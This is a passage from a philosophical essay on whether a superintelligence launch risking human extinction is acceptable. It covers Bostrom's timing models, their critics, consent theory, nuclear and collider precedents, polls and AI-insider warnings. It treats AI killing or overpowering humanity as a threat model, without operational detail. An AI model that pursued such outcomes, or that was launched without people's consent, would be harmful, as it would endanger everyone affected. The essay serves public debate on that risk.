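The mathematician Olle Häggström, who regards Bostrom as a major influence, makes a similar complaint. In *Full speed ahead!*, he imagines asking an average person what chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030 they would accept for the prospect of living to 1,000. He doubts they would say 95%, 20%, or even 1%, and expects them to ask what he had been smoking. An enthusiast could reply that people are confused about what they really want. Häggström calls that reply paternalistic. He doesn't oppose all paternalism, but he rejects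 the kind that would accept a 95% risk of killing everyone to offer people long lives.

Häggström is harsher about Bostrom's statement that he is only exploring one perspective, calling it "a kind of deniability clause". Whenever critics object that the advice is reckless, Bostrom can say it isn't his. Häggström thinks Bostrom should take responsibility for publishing this half of the analysis now and leaving the other half for a future that may never come. In the online discussion, Bostrom admitted that the other half "might never get done".

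Bostrom defended his method by comparing it to his earlier papers, which worked out what follows from the impersonal view. If the truth about ethics is complicated, he argued, it makes sense to study one element at a time. That is reasonable, since a philosopher can explore an assumption without endorsing it. But his wording doesn't always reflect this limited aim. He calls surgery the "appropriate analogy" for superintelligence without adding that this holds only if we ignore everyone who might be born later. The version on his website says it "becomes clear" that our life expectancy is higher if superintelligence comes reasonably soon, while the LessWrong version calls this "plausible".

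The 97% figure is the part most likely to be misread. When a reader described that risk as acceptable under the model, Bostrom answered that the model was "not meant to show" this. It shows only that launching superintelligence raises life expectancy at any risk up to that level, and he built the later models to include things it leaves out. He also says that the analysis doesn't by itself support any policy. Yet the table that gives the figure is headed "Acceptable AI-risk". Häggström says the thought of policymakers getting hold of the paper gives him nightmares, and Kulveit expected people to quote it loosely as a reason to accelerate, which Bostrom conceded was plausible.

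In a footnote, Bostrom says that the probability of doom could also stand for the expected fraction of humanity that dies. The same reader pointed out that the simple model would then treat a 97% chance that everyone dies the same as a certainty that 97% of people die and the rest live for 1,400 years. Almost anybody would call the second a monstrous crime. The reader argued that the first is even worse if future generations matter even slightly, because in the second case the surviving 3% could have descendants.

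### What happens when future people count

The impersonal view counts all the good and bad that a choice leads to, including the lives of people who may never be born. Bostrom says he showed in 2003 that even very long delays can in theory be best on this view, if they lower the risk of extinction. Suppose that humanity could flourish for a billion equally good years. A year's delay loses a billionth of that future. Lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point gains a hundredth of it, which is worth ten million years of delay.

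Bostrom's careful reasoning therefore supports a wait of months on one ethical view and would support one of centuries on the other. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, thought most of the new paper was redundant because the choice of ethical view had already determined the answer. He compared the person-affecting view to that of a sociopath, and argued that earlier generations who followed Bostrom's reasoning would have gambled everything on tiny chances of immortality. Under the simple model, a medieval king would have been justified in using an elixir that had a 5% chance of giving everybody 1,400 years of life and a 95% chance of killing them all, in which case none of us would have been born.

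It is unfair to call someone a sociopath for holding a view that gives equal weight to eight billion people. Some of its supporters are committed altruists who think helping those who exist matters more than creating extra happy people. As one participant in the discussion pointed out, most people don't behave as if they cared much about the distant future. They are having fewer children, and respondents to a survey by Schubert and colleagues didn't judge human extinction to be uniquely bad when asked in the most straightforward way. Habryka replied that governments plan decades ahead for the climate and centuries ahead for nuclear waste, and that any politician would be appalled if the whole world became infertile, even if everyone alive still had a happy life.

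Even a small concern for future generations is enough to change the advice, whether or not this argument is settled. The reader who rebuilt the timing model asked what would happen if people gave up 10% of their own life expectancy for the sake of all later generations. With a 20% risk that falls by a tenth each year, the wait would grow from 8 months to 11 years. Life expectancy would fall from about 1,120 years to 1,008, and the risk of extinction at launch would fall from about 19% to 6%. Life expectancy changes slowly near its maximum, so a longer wait reduces it rather little for people now alive, while the benefit to everyone after them is large.

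The impersonal view doesn't always favour delay, however, because humanity could also become extinct while it waits. In *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, Binder (2021) weighs the danger of launching AGI against the danger that builds up from other causes. On this approach, people who care only about humanity's survival should wait until another year would reduce the danger of the launch by less than it adds to the danger from other causes.

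In the same example, with a 20% risk that falls by a tenth each year, the best wait is about 29 years if other dangers have a 0.1% chance of ending humanity each year, and about 8 years if they have a 1% chance. Launching immediately is best only if that chance is above roughly 2.6% a year, which would give humanity less than an even chance of lasting another three decades. In 2000, Yudkowsky believed that nanotechnology posed something like this danger, and if he had been right, his hurry would have made sense on either view. Someone who wants to hurry today for humanity's sake has to name a danger of that size that superintelligence would remove.

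Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and worried that selfish people who value their own survival should accept a higher risk. Better safety techniques might therefore not always make the world safer. Suppose a group would launch at any risk below 30%, and its machine currently has a 40% chance of killing everyone. If a discovery lowers the risk to 25%, the group goes ahead, and everybody else faces a 25% chance of death that they would otherwise have avoided for the time being.

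## May some people take the risk for everyone?

When a group launches a superintelligence at a 25% risk, everyone outside the group faces that chance of death from a decision they had no part in. Emmanuel Charpentier made this complaint about the "singularity bet" in 1998. The consent objection holds that exposing people to a serious risk of death without their consent wrongs them unless something else justifies it, and that good odds aren't enough to justify it. Someone can accept this and still think the gamble is a good one. A man who secretly bets a friend's savings on a horse at generous odds may have made an excellent bet, but he has wronged his friend.

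Someone who bets another person's money on a horse without permission has wronged that person even if the horse wins. In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson (2004) imagines an engineer who must decide whether to reinforce a bridge before a very heavy load crosses it. Without the work, the bridge has a 50% chance of collapsing. She decides not to reinforce it, and it holds. Few people would say that this outcome made her decision right. If the consent objection is correct, people who launched a superintelligence and got lucky would likewise have wronged everyone they endangered, including those who were glad of the result.

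### Two complaints about Russian roulette

Critics compare building superintelligence to Russian roulette for different reasons. Tam Hunt, a lawyer and philosopher, and Yampolskiy used the comparison in the magazine *Nautilus* in 2023 to make a point about the odds. They argued that controlling a superintelligence would require people to explain and predict its choices, and to check those explanations and predictions, which people can't do for a mind far beyond their own. They concluded that even a "safer" AI would be a revolver with "a live round in almost every chamber". If they are right, the odds are enough to show that the gamble is a bad idea, without a theory of consent.

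Yampolskiy's survey of reasons for not worrying about AI includes an entry called "Let's Gamble", about people who think that only a few possible AIs are malevolent, so we may get a neutral or kind one by luck. He replies that gambling with the future of civilisation "doesn't seem like a good proposition". This is also a judgement about whether the bet is good, and it doesn't address who may place it.

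Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and author of a leading AI textbook, is more concerned with who takes the risk. ITU's *Moving AI governance from principles to practice* describes a 2024 media briefing at which he called it unacceptable for private entities to play Russian roulette with the whole human race "for private gain". Players of the ordinary game risk only their own lives. In February 2026, according to Bove's *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race* (2026), Russell said governments that let private entities risk everyone's lives this way were guilty of "a total dereliction of duty".

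Bostrom's reply that superintelligence is more like risky surgery works better against Hunt and Yampolskiy than against Russell. Surgery has benefits that roulette lacks, but a surgeon still needs the patient's permission. Jan Kulveit complained that Bostrom's analysis left out the patient's preferences. Bostrom answered that the patient presumably makes the final decision, and that somebody can work out the trade-offs to inform a choice without settling who should make it. That is a fair defence of the calculation, but it also means that a company can't use the calculation to show that it may go ahead.

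The words "for private gain" matter too. Hansson points out that risking my own life to earn a fortune is morally different from risking somebody else's. Yampolskiy thinks any ethics panel would object to AI developers judging the dangers of their own products, because their careers and share options depend on the answer. He adds that software users typically must click "Agree" on terms that free the developer from all responsibility. Clicking is poor evidence that users consent to the risk, and people who have never used the product haven't agreed to any terms.

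Russell believes the heads of the main AI companies want to stop racing but can't do so alone, because competitors would overtake them and investors would replace them. This may make them less blameworthy, but it doesn't entitle them to endanger third parties. It also helps explain why he directs his criticism at governments. A government can license a nuclear reactor on behalf of citizens who can vote it out of office, but it is harder to see how the American government could accept a risk of extinction on behalf of Kenyans, who have no vote in its elections.

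### What Singularitarians offered instead of consent

The *Singularitarian Principles* contain two ideas that bear on the objection, although Yudkowsky proposed neither as an answer to it. The first is Independence, which means that a Singularitarian doesn't need the others' permission and would carry on alone if all the rest died in a road accident. Strictly, the principle covers only permission from other Singularitarians, but in practice someone who followed it could start work without asking anyone.

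Yudkowsky supported Independence by arguing that an organisation of a thousand people is only a delusion shared by a thousand minds, perhaps useful, but without "any real moral force". If so, no parliament or company board can consent on other people's behalf, but each person can still object to being killed. This makes it harder to justify imposing a risk on everyone, because permission would have to come from over eight billion individuals.

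The movement's libertarian background creates a similar difficulty. Yudkowsky compared Nonsuppression to the anarcho-capitalist rule that people may use force only against those who attack them first. Someone who learns that a stranger's experiment has a one in four chance of killing her could reasonably think that the stranger has attacked first. Yudkowsky also wrote that people can't trust themselves to steer the future without ethical safeguards, and that he couldn't presume to know better than the people developing technologies he feared. He took this as a reason not to stop them, but it would also be a reason not to stake everybody's life on his own judgement.

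The second idea is Globalism, which requires Singularitarians to share whatever fate they expect for the rest of humanity. They can want to become gods if they think everyone else can too. Yudkowsky said this was a matter of definition and had nothing to do with morals or motives, just as a person who wants liberty only for himself isn't a libertarian.

Sharing a danger has some value. A pilot who is on board has a strong reason to check the engines, and we can be more confident that she believes the aircraft is safe. But passengers can still object if the pilot is drunk, even though she shares the danger. Her presence shows that she accepts the risk for herself, which nobody disputes.

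People who face the same risk may also have very different reasons to accept it. In a footnote, Bostrom mentions glory, profit and influence as motives some people might have for hurrying. A founder who hopes to be remembered for ending disease might accept odds that a nurse with two small children would refuse. If the launch went wrong, the nurse would die too, without having chosen the risk.

Yudkowsky hoped that a Friendly AI might respect every individual's choices. People who didn't want to live for ever or merge with a machine could then decline. This would be a real kind of consent, but it would come after the launch, so it would protect people only if the launch had gone well.

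### Why everyone can't have a veto

The simplest remedy, forbidding any risk that the people exposed to it haven't accepted, would also forbid most of ordinary life. A driver, for example, slightly raises the risk of death for everyone in the towns she drives through. If everyone exposed to a risk could veto it, Hansson writes, I could stop you from driving and you could stop me from heating my house with coal, until we had "a society of stalemates".

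The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick raised the problem in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He asked how likely an action must be to kill someone before it violates that person's rights. Nozick thought that believers in rights would struggle to justify ignoring risks below some threshold. They hold that stealing even a pin violates the owner's rights, so they recognise no minimum size of harm, and it is unclear why they should recognise a minimum probability.

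The limit on permissible risk is hard to place, but some risks are above any plausible limit. Hansson reports that the most common proposals for a negligible risk of death are one in 100,000 and one in a million, and that few people propose anything above one in 10,000. He stresses that people's accepting these levels doesn't make them acceptable. Russell has suggested that we might tolerate a one in 100 million risk of extinction from AI, while some chief executives acknowledge something nearer one in ten, according to Koch's *The men who made AI think it might kill us all*. One in ten is ten million times Russell's figure and a thousand times the highest of Hansson's.

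A risk can be too large to ignore without being wrong to take, since people accept dangerous operations when the benefits are great enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on risk, also by Hansson, suggests that everyone has a right not to be put at risk, but that other considerations can sometimes override it. It is hard to say when. Philosophers have proposed several conditions that might replace actual consent, and a launch of superintelligence would have to meet at least one of them.

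### A risk in everyone's interest

One proposal is that people have no complaint about a risk that leaves them better off on average. Whether a launch would do this depends on how long they have left to live. Suppose that a successful launch would add 20 years to everyone's life and that a failed one would kill everyone at once. If a person has *L* years left and the risk is *x*, launching raises their life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × (*L* + 20) is more than *L*, which means when

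*x* < 20/(*L* + 20).

For someone with 9 years left, the limit is 20/29, or about 69%. For someone with 60 years left, it is 20/80, or 25%.

| Choice | Average years for someone with 9 left | Average years for someone with 60 left |
|---|---|---|
| No launch | 9 | 60 |
| Launch at 20% risk | 23.2 | 64 |
| Launch at 40% risk | 17.4 | 48 |
| Launch at 75% risk | 7.3 | 20 |

Both people gain at a risk of 20% and lose at 75%. At 40%, the older person gains 8.4 years and the younger one loses 12. A developer who launched a superintelligence at that risk couldn't claim to be acting in everyone's interest, and couldn't launch it only for the people who want it.

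If success would bring a life expectancy of 1,400 years, as in Bostrom's models, the limits rise to about 99% and 96%. Both people would then prefer almost any launch to none, but they would still disagree about when to launch. Suppose that the risk is 40% today and falls each year by a tenth of what remains, and that each person has a constant yearly chance of dying. By Bostrom's formula, the older person should want to launch immediately, while the younger one should want to wait about ten and a half years, until the risk has fallen to 13%.

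The wait would raise the younger person's chance of reaching the long life from 60% to 73%, but it would cut the older person's from 60% to 27%, because he would probably die before it ended. Bostrom accepts that such conflicts exist, and says that the old, sick, poor and miserable should generally prefer an earlier launch than people who are comfortable and secure.

Even where everyone stands to gain, the proposal leaves out consent. A competent adult can refuse an operation that would lengthen her life on average, and a surgeon who operated anyway would wrong her. She might be more cautious than the average person, or want to see her daughter married first. If a risk is in somebody's interest, that is a good reason to offer it to them, but they still have to be asked.

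### Should the worse off count for more?

One could try to settle conflicts of interest by giving extra weight to people who are badly off. Bostrom argues that this favours an earlier launch, because the worse off have less to lose and more to gain, and those who are old or ill can't wait for better odds. He adds that poor people can generally expect to die sooner than rich people, even though poor countries have younger populations.

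In the example with one person of each kind and a 40% risk, launching is the worse choice if a year counts equally for both people, because the younger person loses more than the older one gains. Launching becomes the better choice if a year for the older person counts more than about 1.43 times as much as a year for the younger one (12 divided by 8.4). So a fairly modest extra weight could decide whether everyone faces a 40% chance of death.

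So it matters who is worse off, and Bostrom considers several measures. The old are worse off if we count the years people have left, and the young are worse off if we count the years they have already had. Bostrom rejects the second measure with an example in which a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old will both die at 30 without a drug, and there is only one dose, yet the 10-year-old doesn't seem to have a stronger claim to it.

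Bostrom thinks it more plausible to count the total length of a life. Suppose the person with 9 years left is 80 and the person with 60 left is 20. They will die, on average, at 89 and 80, so by this measure the younger one is worse off. In rich countries, Bostrom expects older people to be worse off, because the young can look forward to decades of medical progress. But if he is right, young people have more than 60 years left, and so more to lose from a failed launch.

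Another view is that dying before about 70 is a misfortune, but living much longer adds little. Bostrom calls this the "full cup" view and recognises that it would favour the young and a much later launch. He rejects it because people who see little point in extra years at 85 may be thinking of illness and loneliness, which a superintelligence might cure. His objection seems right, but the decision about when to launch still depends heavily on how we measure the value of a longer life, which philosophers dispute and most people have never considered.

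Giving extra weight to the worse off is a reasonable rule for sharing out medicine or money, but there is also a limit to what it can justify. Few people think it allows a dying man to make a healthy neighbour play Russian roulette with him, even if a win would save his life. The neighbour is better off than he is, but her life isn't a resource for other people to distribute.

### What people would have agreed to

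Nobody can get the consent of all eight billion people, so some philosophers ask what people would agree to under fair conditions. The economist John Harsanyi and the philosopher John Rawls both imagined people choosing the rules of a society without knowing who they would be in it. Harsanyi assumed they had an equal chance of being anyone, so they would choose whatever was best on average. In the example, someone with an even chance of being the older or the younger person would accept a launch at any risk below about 37%.

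Rawls didn't let the people in his thought experiment use probabilities, and he concluded that they would make the worst position in society as good as possible. That seems to rule out any gamble with extinction. But many people will die today if nothing changes, and a successful launch this morning might have saved some of them, so a supporter of launching can also claim to be helping those in the worst position. The answer depends on which rule people follow and how somebody describes the outcomes. Hansson objects, for much the same reason, that people in such a situation wouldn't all adopt the same rule for dealing with risk.

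In T. M. Scanlon's version, from *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), people know who they are. An act is wrong if every principle that would permit it is one that somebody could reasonably reject. We compare people's objections one at a time instead of adding them up. Suppose that there are three older people for every younger one and the risk is 40%. Together the three gain about 25 years and the younger person loses 12, so Harsanyi's chooser would launch. But the younger person loses more than any one older person gains, which is 8.4 years. If average years are the right measure of an objection, hers is the strongest.

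In the book, Scanlon himself treated the probability of harm mainly as a guide to how much care people have to take, rather than simply scaling down an objection to match it. We can't reasonably reject air travel because an aircraft may one day fall on somebody's house, as long as airlines take proper precautions. On this approach, if a developer could greatly reduce the risk by waiting two years but launched immediately, it would struggle to show that it had been careful enough.

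Every version assumes that people would agree, but that doesn't mean they have agreed. Doctors treat unconscious patients assuming they would want treatment, but only because the patients can't answer and may die before they wake up. Most people are conscious and can say whether they accept the risk.

People are also bad at guessing what others would accept. In a study Bostrom cites, more than two thirds of hospital patients aged 80 or over would give up at most one month of a remaining year in return for excellent health. The people who made decisions for them underestimated this reluctance. Bostrom uses the study to show that old people value their lives. It also counts against letting anyone else decide what an 80-year-old would risk for a cure for ageing.

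### Fair exchange

Hansson's own proposal starts from driving, which seems acceptable because you put me at risk when you drive and in return I may put you at risk when I drive. He extends this to exchanges of different risks and benefits. On his view, exposing a person to a risk is acceptable if it is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage.

The simple form of this exchange can't justify building superintelligence. Very few people are able to build one, so the rest of us would gain nothing from having the same permission. The danger would also grow if many groups used that permission. Millions of people can drive because each driver adds so little danger, but ten superintelligence launches, each with an independent 10% chance of killing everyone, would leave humanity with only about a 35% chance of survival.

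The wider form, in which a developer might offer cures and wealth in return for the risk, is more promising. In Hansson's example of how such a bargain can go wrong, a polluting factory benefits Sweden as a whole while the people who live nearby bear all the damage to health. The bargain would be similarly unfair if a few shareholders got most of the wealth from superintelligence while everyone on Earth bore the risk. To meet Hansson's standard, a launch would need arrangements already in place to ensure that each person benefited. A company's promise to be generous later wouldn't be enough, since nobody could enforce it if the company controlled a superintelligence.

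### Compensation

We often let people take risks on condition that they pay for any damage, as with drivers, who carry insurance. Nozick saw a problem with making this a general rule. If people could break your arm whenever they were willing to pay for the injury, you would live in fear, and nobody would compensate you for the fear if the attack never came.

If humanity went extinct, no one would be left to pay or receive compensation. So the threat of having to pay for damage, which makes a factory owner careful, gives an AI developer no additional reason to be careful about extinction.

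Steigleder's *Risk and Rights* cites a 1997 article in which David McCarthy defended the view that people have a right against the risk itself, not only against the harm. A developer who put people at risk would then owe them compensation even if the harm never happened, and could pay it in advance. If people accepted a 10% chance of death for $100,000 each, which is probably far too little for most readers, paying all 8.2 billion people would cost $820 trillion, or about seven years of world output. No company could pay that, and the people who would refuse at any price would still not have agreed.

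### Nobody agreed to die of old age either

A supporter of superintelligence can reply that doing without it also leads to deaths that nobody agreed to. If a government bans superintelligence, a woman with incurable cancer loses what may be her only chance, and no one asked her. Yampolskiy told the podcast The Great Simplification (2026) that a pause was not enough and that "it has to be a permanent ban". Such a ban would bind everyone alive and everyone born later. The supporter can then ask why a few people may refuse the gamble for everyone if a few people may not take it.

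This reply is right that every available option exposes some people to a danger they didn't choose, so we can't decide between the options on lack of consent alone. That doesn't settle whether the two options are equally objectionable.

Many people think that killing is worse than letting die. The philosopher Philippa Foot imagined rescuers who are hurrying to save five people when they find somebody trapped on the road. Foot thought they may not drive over that person to reach the five, although they may leave one person to drown if saving him would mean that five others die. A developer who launches a fatal machine kills people, while one who decides not to build it lets people die of diseases that the developer didn't give them.

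Suppose we apply this distinction just by treating each year of life that a launch would destroy as ten times as important as a year it would add. If people have 40 years left and success would add 20, the highest acceptable risk falls from 33% to about 5%. But if success would add 1,400 years, it falls only from 97% to 77%, because a large enough prize outweighs the extra importance. The distinction can protect people from a gamble with an enormous prize only if it rules out some ways of saving people, however many they would save, as Foot's example suggests.

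The distinction between doing harm and allowing it also gives a stronger defence to a developer who holds back than to a government that enforces a ban. A police officer who stops an ambulance does more than let the patient die, but she may still stop it if the driver is about to take a short cut through a crowd. The patient has a claim to help, but not to help that endangers the lives of people who haven't agreed to the risk. Someone who thinks only outcomes matter will reject this and return to the calculations, where the answer depends heavily on the chance of success and on whether future people count.

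Another difference is that a later government can lift a ban that turns out to be a mistake, but nobody can reverse an extinction. This is a strong reason for humanity to wait, but it doesn't help the woman with cancer. If she dies during the delay, that is as final for her as dying in a failed launch. The reason is also weaker if the ban is likely to become permanent, as Bostrom fears and Yampolskiy hopes.

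Nozick's work suggests that those who forbid a risky activity may owe something to the people they stop. According to the Fraser Institute's *The Essential Robert Nozick* (2023), he thought a dominant protection agency could forbid other people to enforce their own rights, because such enforcement endangers everyone nearby, but would have to compensate them. He applied a similar principle to an epileptic who is forbidden to drive. He didn't mean it to cover someone who wants to play Russian roulette with unwilling people, because that isn't an ordinary activity that people need to live a normal life.

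AI companies would have a poor claim to compensation under this principle. The principle doesn't cover patients who had hoped a superintelligence would cure them either, because the ban doesn't forbid anything they do. But a society that asks these patients to give up a possible cure to keep everyone else safe has a good reason to spend far more on finding another one.

The comparison with surgery also favours restraint once we consider consent. When a patient refuses an operation, the surgeon doesn't operate, even if the disease will then kill the patient. Nobody says that refusing needs the same permission as operating. But superintelligence would be one operation on everybody, like surgery on conjoined twins that could kill them both and that only one of them wants. If either twin can refuse, the one who wants the surgery may die without it, but if either can insist, the other may die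 on the operating table.

Most of us would probably not let the surgeon begin when only two people are involved. But the consent objection can't reasonably require unanimity among eight billion, because one person's refusal could then condemn everyone else to die of diseases that a nearly safe machine would cure. It does require that the people at risk decide, through some procedure that those who lose could accept as fair, and a company's private decision to launch doesn't meet that requirement.

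### The atmosphere and the colliders

Small groups of scientists have judged a possible danger to the whole world before. In the summer of 1942, the physicist Edward Teller asked whether an atomic bomb might get hot enough to fuse the nitrogen in the air, starting a reaction that would spread around the planet. Hans Bethe soon found reasons why it wouldn't. In a later Los Alamos report, Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller concluded that the burning air would always lose more energy as radiation than it gained from fusion, so the fire would go out. They still recommended more work, because the argument was complicated and lacked satisfactory experimental support. The report is dated August 1946, a year after the first bomb exploded.

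Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, later said that he would have stopped if the chance of disaster had been above about three in a million. Bethe denied that there had ever been such a probability and considered the disaster impossible. If Compton's memory was right, his limit was more than 30,000 times stricter than one in ten.

The public knew nothing about this. The physicists' excuse was the war and the fear that Germany would get the bomb first. But Germany surrendered two months before the test in July 1945, and they still went ahead. People who defend secrecy or haste today by pointing to a rival could likewise keep racing after the rival is no longer a threat.

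The scientists were right about the atmosphere, but weapon designers sometimes made mistakes. In 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll that was about two and a half times as powerful as expected, because its designers had overlooked a reaction in one form of lithium. Fallout reached Marshall Islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, none of whom had agreed to take part.

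Hansson remarks that for non-experts, the possibility that the experts are wrong may be the largest part of the risk. Suppose reviewers put the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, but one such review in a thousand contains a serious mistake, and the true risk in those cases is one in a hundred. The overall risk is then about one in 100,000, which is 10,000 times the reviewers' figure and comes almost entirely from the chance of a mistake.

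Physicists handled later fears more openly. In 1999, before a new collider started up at the Brookhaven laboratory in New York, people worried that it might create a black hole or a form of matter that would convert the Earth into more of itself. The laboratory's director asked four physicists to investigate, and they published their reasoning. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, published a similar review in 2008 before starting the Large Hadron Collider. Both reviews relied partly on the fact that cosmic rays have caused comparable or more violent collisions throughout the universe for billions of years without destroying the Moon or the stars.

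This was much better than the wartime procedure, since outsiders could check the argument before the machines started, and some found faults in it. One group of physicists had used the cosmic-ray evidence to put the chance of disaster at Brookhaven below one in 50 million, which they found reassuring. Adrian Kent pointed out that, with six billion people alive, this bound allowed for up to 120 expected deaths. Few laboratories would get permission for an experiment they expected to kill 120 people. The stronger case for safety rested on physical theory as well as on the bound. The laboratories also chose the reviewers, who were physicists, and nobody asked the public whether the knowledge was worth even a tiny risk.

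Superintelligence is a harder case. There is no natural experiment to consult, like cosmic rays striking the Moon, and no well-tested theory that predicts what such a mind would do, like the one for hot nitrogen. In both earlier cases, the scientists defended going ahead by arguing that there was no danger worth considering. If that was true, the public had almost nothing to consent to. Somebody who thinks a launch has a one in ten chance of killing everyone can't use the same defence.

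## Has humanity been asked, and how could it be?

Nobody has held a vote on whether to build a superintelligence. Pollsters have asked related questions, mostly in the United States, and found a great deal of unease. How much we can learn about consent from these polls depends on the questions.

### What people say when pollsters ask

Quinnipiac University, in Connecticut, asked American adults how concerned they were that future AI systems could threaten human survival. According to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned, which makes 73%. (The sample was 1,202 people, according to a Turkish news report, Anadolu Ajansı's *ABD'lilerin yüzde 73'ü yapay zekanın insanlığın varlığını tehdit edebileceğinden endişe duyuyor*.)

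The Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, asked 2,140 American adults between 24 and 28 September about the speed of AI development. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly in the United States and 8% too slowly. Among Democrats, 76% thought it was too quick, as did 54% of Republicans. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that 63% already said "too quickly" in February, before the summer's alarming news about AI.

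Ipsos surveyed 32 countries for *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* and found that people in Asia and Latin America were more excited about AI, while people in Europe and North America were more nervous. About three in five people live in Asia, so American polls are a poor guide to how a worldwide vote would go.

None of these questions measures consent to a risk. A patient consents to an operation after the surgeon has told her what it is for, how likely it is to kill her and what will happen without it. She may be very worried and still want it. Two people can truthfully say they are "somewhat concerned" about superintelligence when one thinks it has a 1% chance of killing everybody and the other thinks the chance is 50%, and they might give opposite answers about whether to go ahead.

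"Too fast" is vaguer still, because people who say it may be thinking about their jobs. Even people who worry about humanity's survival may not have a superintelligence with bad goals in mind. Quinnipiac found that 52% of Americans were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, while 33% were more concerned about AI agents doing so on their own.

Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 American adults conducted between 29 September and 5 October 2025, contains the closest thing to a consent question. Respondents read a description of "superhuman AI", including that supporters expected enormous benefits and critics warned of extreme risks, and then said how it should be developed. About 30% said it never should be, and another 34% said only after somebody had confirmed that it could be controlled and made safe. Just 16% wanted companies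 to build it in the normal course of business or as quickly as possible.

This is decent evidence that most Americans would refuse the gamble on present terms. But Bryson Gillette gave respondents no figure for the risk, and some seem to have misread the questions. 23% called the potential extinction of humanity a bad reason not to build superhuman AI. A few of them may have thought extinction far-fetched, but others probably meant that extinction itself would be bad.

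Poll results also depend on the options offered. Just under two thirds of Bryson Gillette's respondents supported an immediate pause until AI was proven safe. A year later, Quinnipiac offered four options, and 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until its safety could be evaluated, while 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, from the same month, also found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it. The likelier explanation seems to be that many people who would accept a pause prefer something milder when offered it, though opinion may instead have softened during the year.

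A better poll is easy to design. Pollsters could tell each of four randomly chosen groups a different risk of extinction (1%, 5%, 10% or 20%), give them all the same account of the benefits and of life without superintelligence, and ask whether to build it. A random sample of 10,000 people from around the world would give a margin of error of about one percentage point, since the size of the population hardly affects it.

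The hard part of asking humanity would be deciding what to do with the result, because even if 90% said yes, about 820 million people would have said no.

### What the people building it say

People who work on AI have stated the risk more bluntly than most pollsters. In an open letter dated 28 July 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They wanted the ability to slow down, which nobody yet has, and looked to governments for it rather than their employers.

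Six weeks later Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned and left the industry. He wrote on X that the two companies were "gambling with our lives". Stanciuc (2026) sets out his argument in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate to the pressure they were under, though he didn't call it fake. He said that researchers who could see the hazards carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped. He also said that private companies shouldn't be making this decision alone.

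Sceptics often suspect that warnings like this are advertising, because saying a product could end the world implies that it is powerful. In Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), Coxon denied that his warning was "a marketing stunt" and said that executives who sounded measured in the press expressed fear in private. He left two months before his shares in Anthropic would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), so he had little to gain by exaggerating. That is a good reason to think he was sincere, though he could still be wrong about the odds.

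Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's alignment science, the research meant to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. He replied publicly that Coxon was correct. He wrote of the chance that AI would kill all humans, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but added that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence".

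By Bostrom's figures, about 62 million people die each year, so the average person has roughly a 7% or 8% chance of dying from disease, accidents, old age or any other ordinary cause in the next ten years. If Hubinger is right, AI is more likely to kill that person than all of those causes combined.

His figure is a personal estimate of the risk from every developer's AI. It doesn't show how much the risk would fall if Anthropic stopped, or if every developer did, and people would need to know that before they could agree to anything.

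Hubinger was trying to warn people and demanded nothing, so Newport's *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay* isn't quite right to treat the exchange as a threat. Hubinger's job is also to reduce the danger, which makes his decision to stay easier to defend than that of a colleague who makes the models more capable. But warning people is not the same as asking their permission. Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), and none of those people could refuse the risk by replying.

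A public veto would have to rest on something other than companies' promises to stop if things go badly, because companies can withdraw those promises. Anthropic, for example, has removed from its charter a pledge to halt development of its models if it failed to control their risks, according to The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026).

### The Statement on Superintelligence

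In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks from technology, published a short statement calling for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". The prohibition would stay in force until there is "strong public buy-in" and "broad scientific consensus" that developers will do it "safely and controllably". More than 71,000 people have signed the statement.

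The two conditions are necessary, but the signatories don't say that meeting them would be enough, so a person who never wants superintelligence can sign without contradiction. The wording is much vaguer about whose approval is needed, and how much. The "public" could be Americans, the citizens of whichever country builds the machine, or everyone on Earth, and "strong" could mean 51% or 90%.

"Buy-in" is also weaker than consent. Managers seek buy-in for a plan they have already chosen, whereas consent includes the option to refuse. The Future of Life Institute used the stronger word in its press release *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, complaining that companies were going ahead without "broad public consent".

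Bryson Gillette's survey suggests how the conditions would work together. Only 16% of Americans supported building superhuman AI on something like present terms, which isn't strong buy-in. If scientists agreed it was safe, the 34% who were waiting for that might also say yes. Support would then be about 50%, or 66% counting the people whose answers the pollsters called ambiguous. The 30% who said "never" would presumably still refuse. Somebody would have to decide whether two thirds of Americans may overrule the rest, and whether the answer binds anyone outside America.

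The public hasn't necessarily endorsed the Statement itself. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, thezvi repeats the organisers' figure of 64% agreement. The same percentage of Bryson Gillette's respondents wanted superhuman AI either never or only once it was safe, but neither position made the public's approval a condition.

For now, the Statement represents the consent of the people who signed it. If governments adopted it, scientists and the public would each have a veto. Many of those scientists work for AI companies or hope to, and nobody has defined who counts as the public.

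### National laws

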